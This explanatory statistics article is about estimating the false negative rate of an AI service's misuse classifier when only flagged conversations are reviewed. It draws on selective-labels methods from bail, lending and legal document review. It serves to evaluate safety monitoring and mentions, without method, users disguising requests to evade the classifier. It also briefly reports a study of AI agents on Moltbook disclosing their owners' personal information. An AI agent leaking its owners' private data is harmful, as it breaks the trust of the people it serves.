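Obradović's bounds require the same people to take both tests. A company whose reviewers see only flagged conversations can't use the bounds to find the classifier's false negative rate, but it can correct its count of misuse among the flagged conversations.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example recognise only 80% of the misuse they read and never mistake a harmless conversation for misuse. The 3,000 cases they confirmed are then 80% of the misuse they read, so the true number is 3,750 and they wrongly cleared 750 conversations. The classifier's true precision is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

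This hardly changes the bounds on the classifier's FNR. The lower bound is still zero, and the worst-case upper bound falls from 99.97% to 99.96%. Under monotone selection, the upper bound stays at 99.9% because it depends only on the flag rate. The largest possible number of missed cases under that assumption, however, rises from 2,997,000 to 3,746,250.

For any given number of unflagged cases, the classifier actually looks better, since more of its flags were right. But the company as a whole does worse, because it takes no action on misuse that its reviewers clear. If the classifier missed 2,997 cases, the rates would be:

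| Share of misuse that reviewers recognise | True precision | Classifier's FNR | Misuse missed by classifier or reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 31.6% | 49% | 51% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 44% | 56% |
| 70% | 42.9% | 41% | 59% |

Reviewer error raises the minimum share of misuse that the whole system misses. If reviewers recognise 80% of the misuse they review, the company misses at least 20%, even if the classifier flags every case.

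The company could estimate how much misuse reviewers clear by having other people reread the cleared conversations. One of the studies behind Obradović's 90% figure for PCR did something similar. Its researchers used three other PCR tests to retest negative samples from people who tested positive soon afterwards. They counted the first result as a false negative if at least two of the three tests were positive.

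But a second reader can make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both are AI models of the same kind. If both miss disguised requests, the company will overestimate how much misuse its reviewers recognise, and its corrected precision will still be too low.

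## Bail and loan decisions, where outcomes follow approval

A court learns whether a defendant will come back for the next hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. Similarly, banks see defaults only on the loans they made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes such data as selectively labelled, meaning that researchers know the true outcome only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

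*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is closely related to verification bias in medicine. In courts and banks, however, the people making decisions often know things that aren't in the records. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in the courtroom, and a loan applicant knows whether another bank has made a better offer. That makes it hard to assume that outcomes are missing at random, even among cases whose records look identical.

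| | Bail in New York City | Loans at an Australian bank | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a known outcome | Released defendants | Funded applications | Flagged conversations |
| Share of all cases | 73.6% | About a third | 0.1% |
| Expected risk of the other cases | Higher | Higher | Much lower |

Bail and loan outcomes are known only for the people judges and banks trusted enough to approve, whereas misuse review covers only the conversations a classifier rated most suspicious. The same methods can be used in both situations, but they have much more data to work with when most cases have a known outcome.

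### Judges who differ in leniency

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk state law told judges to consider, and tested whether it ranked defendants better than the judges did.

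To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done, they used a method called contraction:

1. Start with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, 82.9% of those they saw. The outcomes of all these people are known.
2. Suppose that the court had also jailed the riskiest of them, according to the algorithm, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.
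3. Compare the failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the people whom the stricter judges actually released.

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number of additional defendants, starting with those the algorithm ranked riskiest, would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%.

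This comparison is fair only if the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that they did, because cases mostly went to whichever judge was working in that courtroom that day. The lenient judges might still have been unusually good at spotting risks that the records don't show. To check, the researchers used outcomes from the lenient judges' cases to predict outcomes for defendants released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such advantage.

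Contraction only removes people from the released group, so it uses only outcomes that were observed. An AI company could likewise use its existing reviews to work out how much confirmed misuse it would stop catching if it raised its threshold. Those reviews wouldn't be enough to assess a lower threshold, which would add conversations that nobody has reviewed.

Kleinberg and colleagues let an algorithm choose everyone to release, including people whom judges had jailed, so they had to estimate outcomes that nobody had observed. They first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. But if judges never released young men with gang tattoos, and the records didn't mention tattoos, the estimate would give these men the failure rate of young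 men without tattoos, which could be much too low.

So they repeated the calculation with higher failure rates for defendants whom even the lenient judges would have jailed. The most extreme version assumed that all of these defendants would have failed to appear. The algorithm's estimated reduction in failures to appear then fell to about 14%, which was 58% of the original estimate. Most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for those people were known.

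### A limit on the hidden difference

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this kind of check into a general method. Let X be everything recorded about a case. D is 1 if the case has a known outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 for the outcome of interest, such as a default. The method centres on the "confounding function":

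δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

δ(x) is the difference in risk between unlabelled and labelled cases with the same recorded features x. Researchers can estimate the risk for labelled cases, μ(x), from the data, but not the risk for unlabelled cases, so they have to choose a lower and an upper limit for δ(x) and defend them.

The assumptions from the earlier cases each correspond to a choice of these limits. If both limits are zero, outcomes are missing at random. If only the upper limit is zero, the result is monotone selection among cases with the same records. If δ(x) can be anything from −μ(x) to 1 − μ(x), the method assumes nothing and gives the worst-case bounds.

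Once the limits are fixed, the overall risk for cases of type x is μ(x) + u(x)δ(x), where u(x) is the share of those cases without a label. Let c(x) be 1 if the algorithm flags such a case and 0 if it doesn't. Recall is then

Recall = E[c(X)(μ(X) + u(X)δ(X))] / E[μ(X) + u(X)δ(X)]

where E means the average over all cases. The upper bound on recall is the largest value of this ratio that the limits on δ(x) allow, and the lower bound is the smallest. Because δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, finding the bounds is an optimisation problem, known as a linear-fractional program. Standard software can solve it after converting it to an ordinary linear program.

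A small invented example shows what the optimisation does. A bank received 1,000 loan applications and funded 400. It wants to know what share of all potential defaults a new credit score would catch. Suppose that unfunded applications would default between one and two times as often as funded ones with the same score:

| New score | Funded | Defaults among funded | Not funded | Possible defaults among unfunded |
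|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 to 60 |
| Safe | 300 | 6 | 300 | 6 to 12 |

Recall is highest, at 70/82 or 85%, if the risky group has as many hidden defaults as possible and the safe group has as few as possible. The opposite combination gives the lowest recall, 40/58 or 69%. Setting both groups to their highest values gives 80%, which is between these bounds, so trying one optimistic and one pessimistic default rate for everybody isn't enough to find them.

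The problem is simpler in AI monitoring, because the classifier's flags also determine which conversations get labeled. The numerator of recall is fixed at the 3,000 confirmed cases, so recall depends only on the number of missed cases and falls as that number rises.

### Where the limits can come from

**Multiples of the observed rate.** Researchers can assume that the rate among unlabelled cases is at most Γ times the rate among labelled cases with the same records, so δ(x) is at most (Γ − 1)μ(x). They can also set a minimum multiple, as in the bank example, which used a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2. Other methods limit how strongly hidden factors influenced which cases were selected. Rambachan and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to judge when people made the decisions, and harder still for loans, where first the bank and then the applicant must agree.

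A **proxy outcome** is a related outcome that researchers can see for everyone, such as whether a loan applicant defaulted on a credit card. Researchers who use one assume that it matches the true outcome equally often among labelled and unlabelled cases with the same records.

Suppose that card and loan outcomes match for 97% of funded applicants, and that 2% of unfunded applicants defaulted on a card. Assuming the same match rate for unfunded applicants, the two outcomes would differ for 3% of them. If all of that 3% would have defaulted only on the loan, the loan default rate would be 2% + 3% = 5%. If the 3% instead included everyone who defaulted on a card, only the remaining 1% would have defaulted on the loan. The loan default rate for unfunded applicants is therefore between 1% and 5%.

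**Instruments.** An instrument is something that affects whether a case gets a label but has no connection with the true outcome. The assignment of judges is one example, and the day of the week on which a patient arrives at a hospital may be another. Suppose three judges each see 1,000 randomly assigned defendants:

| Judge | Released | Failed to appear | Possible failure rate if all were released |
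|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 150 | 15% to 25% |
| B | 800 | 160 | 16% to 36% |
| C | 700 | 90 | 9% to 39% |

The low end of each range is the rate if none of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear, and the high end is the rate if all of them would have. Because the judges saw similar people, the true rate must fall within all three ranges, so it is between 16% (judge B's low end) and 25% (judge A's high end).

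Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that such bounds are as narrow as the data allow. They also derive the conditions for getting a single number. With two judges, the formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. Judge A released 200 more people than judge C and had 60 more failures, which gives 30%.

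That is the failure rate of the extra people whom the more lenient judge released. It equals the rate for all defendants only if those extra people are typical. Judges who try to jail the riskiest people first will disagree mainly about fairly risky defendants, so the formula tends to overestimate the overall rate. Here its 30% is above the upper bound of 25%, so the assumption that the extra people are typical must be wrong. Chen and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings.

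They also tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some outcomes to simulate decisions by ten loan officers. Classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. The researchers suggest this is because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another, which makes it unstable.

### Loan applications in Australia

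Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants would default at least as often as similar funded ones, and at most Γ times as often.

The researchers first built a credit score in the usual way, from funded loans alone. If outcomes are missing at random (Γ = 1), the score's AUC is 0.637. If Γ is 1.5, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

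The assumption also affects who gets a loan. The researchers built a more cautious score that uses the highest default risk possible with Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

They then asked whether the usual score was less accurate for people with lower incomes. They measured its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). With Γ = 1, the error was 24% larger for applications below the median income than for those above it. As Γ rises, the two groups' bounds widen, and they begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69.

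This is the breakdown value, at which the conclusion stops holding. Below it, the score must have a larger error for the lower-income group, whatever the missing outcomes are. To argue that there might be no difference, someone would have to believe that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A reader who knows lending can judge whether that is plausible without following the statistics. The conclusion also depends on the measure used. By AUC, the score performed about equally well for both groups even at Γ = 1.

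### Sampling error in the bounds

In Manski's homelessness example, the bounds of 40% and 60% came from a sample of 100 people, so each bound has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points.

The simplest approach is to extend each end by 1.96 standard errors, as for an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed in 2004 that this makes the interval wider than necessary to include the true share 95% of the time. When the bounds are far apart, the true share can't be close to both, so sampling error at only one end is likely to make the interval miss it. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is then enough, and the interval becomes 32% to 68%. When the bounds are close together, the multiple has to rise towards 1.96. Jörg Stoye later refined the method for cases where the distance between the bounds is uncertain.

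Rambachan and colleagues show that intervals of this kind work for measures that average over all cases, such as mean squared error. For recall, they prove only that the estimated bounds approach the true ones as the data grow. In their simulations, where about half of the cases had labels, the bounds on recall were roughly 50% and 54%. Estimates from samples of 500 cases were nearly correct on average.

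### How small Γ has to be for a classifier

If unflagged conversations are misuse at most Γ times as often as flagged ones, the formula for the FNR becomes

FNR ≤ (1 − π)Γ / (π + (1 − π)Γ)

Precision cancels out again, so the bound depends only on Γ and the flag rate. For the running example:

| Γ | Highest misuse rate among unflagged conversations | Most missed misuse | Upper bound on FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
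| 1 (monotone selection) | 30% | 2,997,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 299,700 | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 29,970 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 2,997 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.003% | about 300 | 9% |

The company can claim an FNR of at most 50% only if Γ is no higher than about 0.001, the breakdown value for that claim. The loan study had to consider whether Γ could be 1.69, while the company has to argue that flagged conversations are misuse at least a thousand times as often as unflagged ones. That may well be true, but few people could say from experience whether the right figure is a thousand or a hundred. If it is a hundred, the classifier could be missing 91% of misuse.

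The method also relies on overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. The bank funded some loan applicants and not others with the same income and credit history, so researchers can compare the two groups. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags every conversation above it and none below it, so no flagged conversation has the same score as an unflagged one. If X includes the score, the rate μ(x) is therefore undefined below the threshold and cannot be multiplied by Γ.

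The company could leave the score out of X and compare conversations on the same topic. In the earlier example, where reviewers confirmed 1% of flags on everyday topics and 59% of those on sensitive ones, setting Γ = 1 in both groups gave an upper bound of 155,000 missed cases. Lowering that bound to 3,000, and the bound on the FNR to 50%, would require a Γ of about 0.019. The company would need to show that unflagged conversations are misuse about a fiftieth as often as flagged ones on similar topics, which sounds much easier than showing that they are misuse a thousandth as often.

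Part of the improvement is real, because the grouping takes into account that most traffic is on topics where even flagged conversations are rarely misuse. But the company would still be comparing high-scoring conversations to low-scoring ones. It would also have to defend the limit separately for each group, arguing that misuse occurs in no more than about one in 5,200 unflagged everyday conversations and no more than 1.1% of unflagged sensitive ones.

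### Evidence from scores and later bans

One way for the company to estimate how much misuse it missed is to add up the classifier's scores for all unflagged conversations. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the conversations with a score of 1% are misuse.

*Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) presents a method for evaluating classifiers when some test labels are missing. Dervovic and Cashmore found that worst-case bounds were too wide to be useful even with only 10% to 30% of the labels missing, so they fill in each missing label at random, using a calibrated probability, and then calculate recall. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of plausible recall values.

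Suppose the scores of the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations average 0.01%. The method would fill in about 999 missed cases each time, give or take about 60, and put the FNR between 24% and 26%. This range is narrow because it reflects only the randomness of the draws. If the true average is 0.03%, the FNR is 50%, but the method's results would not show this.

Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their results still hold when the probabilities contain a realistic amount of error. The company can't measure that error below the threshold because it has no labels there. It could calibrate the scores on flagged conversations and assume that the same relationship holds for much lower scores, but this would be least reliable for misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise, which gets the same low scores as harmless conversations.

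A proxy outcome that the company knows for every conversation, such as whether it later banned the account for something else, may not give a better estimate. Suppose these bans match the reviewers' verdicts for 80% of flagged conversations, and 0.1% of unflagged conversations come from accounts that were later banned. If the proxy were also wrong for 20% of unflagged conversations, between 19.9% and 20.1% of them would be misuse. The classifier would then have missed about two million cases, and its FNR would be more than 99.8%.

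The assumption fails because flagged conversations are unusually hard to judge. Most unflagged conversations are ordinary requests from people who never get banned, so bans and true verdicts should match far more often among them. For a false negative rate of 50% or less, they would have to match for about 99.9% of unflagged conversations, and we can't tell from reviews of flagged conversations whether they do.

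### A threshold experiment

The company could also create its own instrument by lowering the threshold for a random sample of conversations. Suppose it does this for 100,000 conversations, without telling users. The usual threshold would flag 100 of them, and the lower one flags 2,000. Reviewers read all 2,000 and confirm 60 as misuse, 30 of which scored above the usual threshold.

The usual threshold therefore missed at least 30 of 60 cases, so its FNR is at least 50% before accounting for sampling error. With only 60 cases, that share has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower bound of about 39% with 95% confidence, still far above the original lower bound of zero. This took 1,900 extra reviews, compared with about 190,000 if the lower threshold had been applied to all traffic.

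Random selection lets the company apply the result to the rest of its traffic. If it had instead lowered the threshold in March and compared the results with February's, a change in users or in the news could also have affected the amount of misuse.

The upper bound hardly moves. The two thresholds work like two judges who see similar defendants:

| Threshold | Confirmed misuse | Conversations without a label | Possible prevalence |
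|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.03% to 99.93% |
| Lower | 0.06% | 98% | 0.06% to 98.06% |

Prevalence must lie within both ranges, so it is between 0.06% and 98.06%. At the usual threshold, the classifier catches misuse in 0.03% of conversations, so its FNR is between 50% and 99.97%. The most lenient New York judges left only 17% of outcomes unknown, but even the lower threshold leaves 98% of conversations without a label.

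The monotone selection assumption slightly lowers the upper bound on the FNR. The lower threshold added 1,900 conversations, of which 30 (1.6%) were misuse. If misuse is no more common among the remaining 98,000, they contain at most about 1,550 cases, and the FNR of the usual threshold is at most 98.1%.

Some researchers have extrapolated from judges' release rates to what would happen if a judge released everyone. This is a fairly small extrapolation when the most lenient judges already release more than 80% of defendants. For the classifier, it would mean extrapolating from 2% of conversations to 100%. A straight line through the results for the two thresholds would give an FNR of 98.1%, the same as the upper bound under monotone selection, because a straight line implies that misuse remains just as common at lower scores. A curve that flattened quickly could give a figure close to 50%,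 and we can't tell from the experiment which is right.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes another approach, which is to assume the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If every loan officer would reject an application, for example, the method counts it as a bad risk. The equivalent for monitoring would be to treat a conversation as harmless if it scores below every threshold the company has tried. But that would count as harmless the misuse that the classifier always scores low, which is the misuse the company is looking for.

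### Comparing two thresholds

The experiment can show which threshold is better, although it cannot establish either one's FNR. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study comparisons of this kind without assuming anything about how cases were selected. They ask whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. They call an algorithm fair if both groups receive a decision, such as bail, at similar rates.

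The missing outcomes are the same for both algorithms, so Liu and colleagues compare the algorithms under one possible set of missing outcomes at a time, instead of comparing the best case for one with the worst case for the other. Sometimes the existing algorithm is inferior under every possible set, and they show how to construct a single replacement that is better under all of them. To calculate exactly how accurate and fair the best algorithms could be, they need the stronger conditions that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap.

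For the two thresholds, let M be the number of misuse cases among the 98,000 conversations that neither one flagged. The usual threshold has an FNR of (30 + M) / (60 + M), and the lower one has an FNR of M / (60 + M):

| Cases that both thresholds missed (M) | FNR, usual threshold | FNR, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 60 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,547 | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| 98,000 | 99.97% | 99.94% |

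In every row, the lower threshold catches twice as much misuse as the usual one, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely above 50%. The company therefore doesn't need to know M to decide whether 30 more confirmed cases are worth 1,900 more reviews. It can't tell whether the lower threshold catches most misuse or hardly any, because it hasn't reviewed any conversations that scored below that threshold.

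## Document searches in lawsuits, where discarded files are sampled

Lawyers preparing for a trial may have to search tens of thousands of documents for the few that matter. They read what the search finds, so they know its precision, but they don't usually read the rest. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much one set of searches had missed.

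The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, used to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals searched with STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents containing chosen words. The lawyers could ask for any number of further searches. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

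Blair and Maron then took random samples of documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge them without knowing that they weren't search results. Across the 40 requests they measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The lawyers had previously seen only retrieved documents, most of which were relevant, so they had no way to notice the relevant ones that the searches had missed. Blair and Maron attribute the misses to searchers' inability to foresee all the words that would appear in relevant documents.

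True recall may have been lower than 20%, so 80% is a minimum for the false-negative rate. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a useful sample of the whole collection would have been too large for the lawyers to read. Blair and Maron therefore sampled only the parts they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and could not count what the searches had missed elsewhere. To lower the upper bound on its false-negative rate, an AI company would have to sample from all its unflagged conversations, not only the most suspicious ones.

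### The elusion test

Lawyers now often use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they are finding few relevant documents, and the software learns from their decisions as they go. Nobody has read the remaining documents, known as the discard pile.

In an elusion test, lawyers review a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the elusion rate, also called the false omission rate. Multiplying that share by the total number of discarded documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents were missed.

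The law firm Sidley describes a case involving the company Deal Genius, where a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones. The official overseeing the document searches pointed out that this elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) of 0.08% implied about 530 missed documents in a pile of about 660,000. Those 530 would be only 1% of all relevant documents if the search had found 50,000, but more than half if it had found 500. Lee and Podolny's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* also makes the point that an elusion rate that is reassuring in one collection may be a warning in another where relevant documents are rare.

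### A court-approved protocol

Even with the right arithmetic, an elusion test covers only documents that nobody read. In an antitrust case against chicken producers, the magistrate judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, ordered a broader check. For a search that used TAR, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 random documents from those that reviewers marked relevant, 500 from those they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 from the discard pile.
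2. Mix the 3,000 documents and give them to a lawyer who knows the case, but not which group each document came from or how anyone had marked it.
3. In each group, multiply the share of sampled documents that this lawyer finds relevant by the size of the group.
4. Divide the estimate for the first group by the total for all three. The result is the estimated recall.

Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the search already found.

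Douglas Forrest, an executive who advises plaintiffs on document searches, shows how much the extra samples can matter. His invented example appears in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
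| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Discard pile | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

Using an elusion test alone means accepting the reviewers' count of 250,000 relevant documents and adding 80,000 missed ones, which gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had read and wrongly rejected most of the missed documents.

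Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a similar result in a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 reviewers used ranking software on 45,004 documents. A sample of the documents they discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied a recall of 100%. But when an expert read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, he found that the team had caught only 64% of the relevant ones. He identified just 73 relevant documents, so the 64% figure could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the 36-point gap between the two estimates.

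Courts have begun to reject elusion tests as the only check. In a lawsuit over insulin prices, the defendant Express Scripts wanted to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its validation sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the judge feared "opaque and potentially unreliable" results and ordered the Broiler Chicken method. She accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall.

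How to validate a search isn't settled everywhere. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a 2018 decision that described elusion tests as useful, but they complain that federal courts have said too little about what counts as a successful search. In July 2026 the parties to another lawsuit were still asking a court to choose between their validation methods (*Joint Status Report*, 2026).

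For the AI service, the three groups are the 3,000 confirmed cases, the 7,000 flagged conversations that reviewers cleared, and the 9,990,000 unflagged conversations. If the reviewers are always right, as the running example assumes, an elusion test of the unflagged conversations is enough to estimate the classifier's own FNR. A company needs samples from all three groups to estimate how much misuse it misses overall if its reviewers make mistakes.

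### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company reviews a random audit sample of n unflagged conversations and finds no misuse. The false omission rate q could still be above zero, since a sample can miss rare cases by chance.

Each sampled conversation is harmless with probability 1 − q, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that would make a clean sample only 5% likely:

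(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is almost equal to −q, so the limit is

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the running example it gives:

| Size of clean sample | Upper limit on q | Most missed misuse | Upper bound on FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 | 50% |
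| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 300 | 9% |

Finding no misuse in a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations also gives the company evidence that unflagged conversations are misuse at most about a thousandth as often as flagged ones (Γ = 0.001). Without the sample, the company had to assume this to claim a false negative rate (FNR) of at most 50%.

The Broiler Chicken protocol's sample of 2,000 discarded documents would be far too small for the AI service. If reviewers found no misuse in 2,000 unflagged conversations, there could still be up to about 15,000 missed cases, which would mean an FNR of 83%. Relevant documents made up 12% of Forrest's collection, whereas confirmed misuse makes up 0.03% of the AI service's conversations.

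To prove that the FNR is at most F, the company needs a clean sample of about

n ≈ 3 × (1 − π) / (πp) × (1 − F) / F

In the example, that is roughly 10,000 × (1 − F) / F. An FNR of 10% requires about 90,000 reviews, nine times as many as the company does now. The number depends on how rare confirmed misuse is, not on the amount of traffic, so a service with ten times as many conversations, flags and confirmed cases would also need about 90,000.

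The company should plan to review more than 90,000 conversations, because even a good classifier misses some misuse. If the true FNR were 5%, the classifier would miss 158 cases, and a sample of 90,000 would have only a 24% chance of including none of them. In that case, the company would have to review about 510,000 conversations for an 80% chance of proving that the FNR is below 10%. It could find up to ten missed cases in that sample and still make the claim. Weighted sampling, which Pinterest uses to estimate how many people see harmful posts, can reduce the number of reviews.

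### When the sample contains misuse

If the sample contains a few cases, the company can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. With x cases in n reviews, the upper end is the value of q at which the chance of finding x or fewer cases is 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which the chance of finding x or more is 2.5%. When x is zero, the lower end is zero, so the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

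For an audit sample of 10,000, each case found represents 999 unflagged conversations:

| Cases found | Estimated missed misuse | 95% interval for missed misuse | Estimated FNR | 95% interval for FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| 1 | about 1,000 | about 25 to 5,600 | 25% | 0.8% to 65% |
| 3 | about 3,000 | about 620 to 8,800 | 50% | 17% to 74% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | about 4,800 to 18,400 | 77% | 61% to 86% |

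Finding misuse moves both ends of the range. If the company found three cases, it could no longer claim to catch most misuse, but it would know that it misses at least 17%.

Unlike the bootstrapped intervals in the PSA simulations, these intervals allow for missed cases even when the data contain none, but a small sample still provides little information. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* gives an example in which lawyers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The elusion rate is between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the discard pile holds 60 to 810 relevant documents, and recall is between 83% and 99%. Three cases in 1,078 unflagged conversations would give the AI company the same interval for q. But with 9,990,000 unflagged conversations and only 3,000 confirmed cases, its recall would be between 4% and about 33%.

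So far precision has been exact, but it would be uncertain too if reviewers had read only 1,000 of the flagged conversations and confirmed 300, as in the earlier example. A simple way to combine the two uncertainties is to allow each a 2.5% chance of error, so that the chance of at least one error is no more than 5%:

1. For a clean audit sample of 10,000, the stricter upper limit on q is about 3.7/n, or 0.037%, which allows up to about 3,690 missed cases.
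2. The lower limit on precision is about 27%, so the classifier caught at least about 2,720 cases.
3. The FNR is therefore at most 3,690 / (3,690 + 2,720), or 58%.

That compares with 50% when precision is known exactly. Most of the difference comes from the stricter limit on q, so reviewing extra unflagged conversations is more useful than reviewing extra flagged ones.

### Six missed disclosures in 361 posts

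Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, carried out an audit like this but mislabeled the result. They studied how often AI agents revealed personal information about their owners on Moltbook, a social network where agents write the posts. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku classified 44,588 posts and rated its confidence in each answer. People then checked random samples of the flagged posts and 361 of the unflagged ones.

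Six of the 361 contained disclosures that the model had missed. Luo and colleagues call 6/361, or 1.7%, the false-negative rate, and conclude that missed disclosures are rare. But the denominator is the number of unflagged posts that people checked, so 1.7% is the false omission rate. To find the FNR, one has to estimate the number of disclosures in each group:

| Classifier's answer | Posts | Disclosures in checked sample | Estimated disclosures |
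|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 331 of 376 | 5,476 |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 132 of 224 | 1,992 |
| No disclosure | 34,987 | 6 of 361 | 582 |
| Total | 44,588 | | 8,050 |

The classifier missed about 582 of 8,050 disclosures, a false negative rate (FNR) of 7%. This estimate rests on only 6 cases in a sample of 361, for which the exact interval gives an FNR between about 3% and 14%. Sampling error in the flagged groups would widen that range.

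For their main results, however, Luo and colleagues counted only high-confidence flags, to get a cautious estimate of how common disclosures were. The 1,992 disclosures with medium confidence then also count as missed, which raises the FNR to 2,574 / 8,050, or 32%. At that cutoff, missed disclosures outnumber false alarms (about 744) by more than three to one, although the paper describes false alarms as the greater concern.

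The researchers misnamed their false omission rate but used it correctly to check their conclusions. They repeatedly changed labels at random to see whether classification errors could explain their findings, and they relabeled each unflagged post as a disclosure with a probability of 1.7%.

Confusing the false omission rate with the FNR would be a far more serious mistake for the AI company. Disclosures made up nearly a fifth of the Moltbook posts, so a false omission rate of 1.7% corresponded to an FNR of 7%. In the running example, the same false omission rate would mean about 166,000 missed cases and an FNR of 98%.

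### Random selection and correct labels

An audit sample needs no assumption about how unflagged conversations differ from flagged ones. The missing-at-random condition, which the Begg–Greenes correction had to assume, holds by design because people review unflagged conversations chosen at random. It holds even if users have learned to evade the classifier, because a disguised harmful request that goes unflagged is as likely to be sampled as a harmless one.

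The sample has to be random. A sample of English conversations, or of conversations users agreed to share, supports conclusions only about conversations of that kind. If privacy rules prevent reviewers from reading some of the traffic, the conclusions apply only to the rest.

The labels also have to be correct, because when misuse is this rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the classifier missed nothing, but reviewers mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for misuse. They would report about ten cases in a sample of 10,000, and the company would estimate an FNR of 77% instead of zero. Ten conversations are few enough for a second reviewer to check.

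Misuse that reviewers fail to recognise is harder to correct for, because it could be anywhere in the sample. If they recognise only 80% of the misuse they read, the upper limit on missed cases from a clean sample of 10,000 rises from about 3,000 to about 3,750. The classifier's maximum FNR stays at 50%, because reviewers would also have wrongly cleared 750 of the misuse cases it flagged. But the classifier and the reviewers could between them miss up to 60% of all misuse, or more if unflagged misuse is better disguised and reviewers recognise less of it.

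In the Redgrave study, researchers showed the expert an AI system's reasons for disagreeing with some of his decisions, and he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. By his own revised standard, his first reading had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether these changes were correct or the AI's reasons had merely persuaded him.

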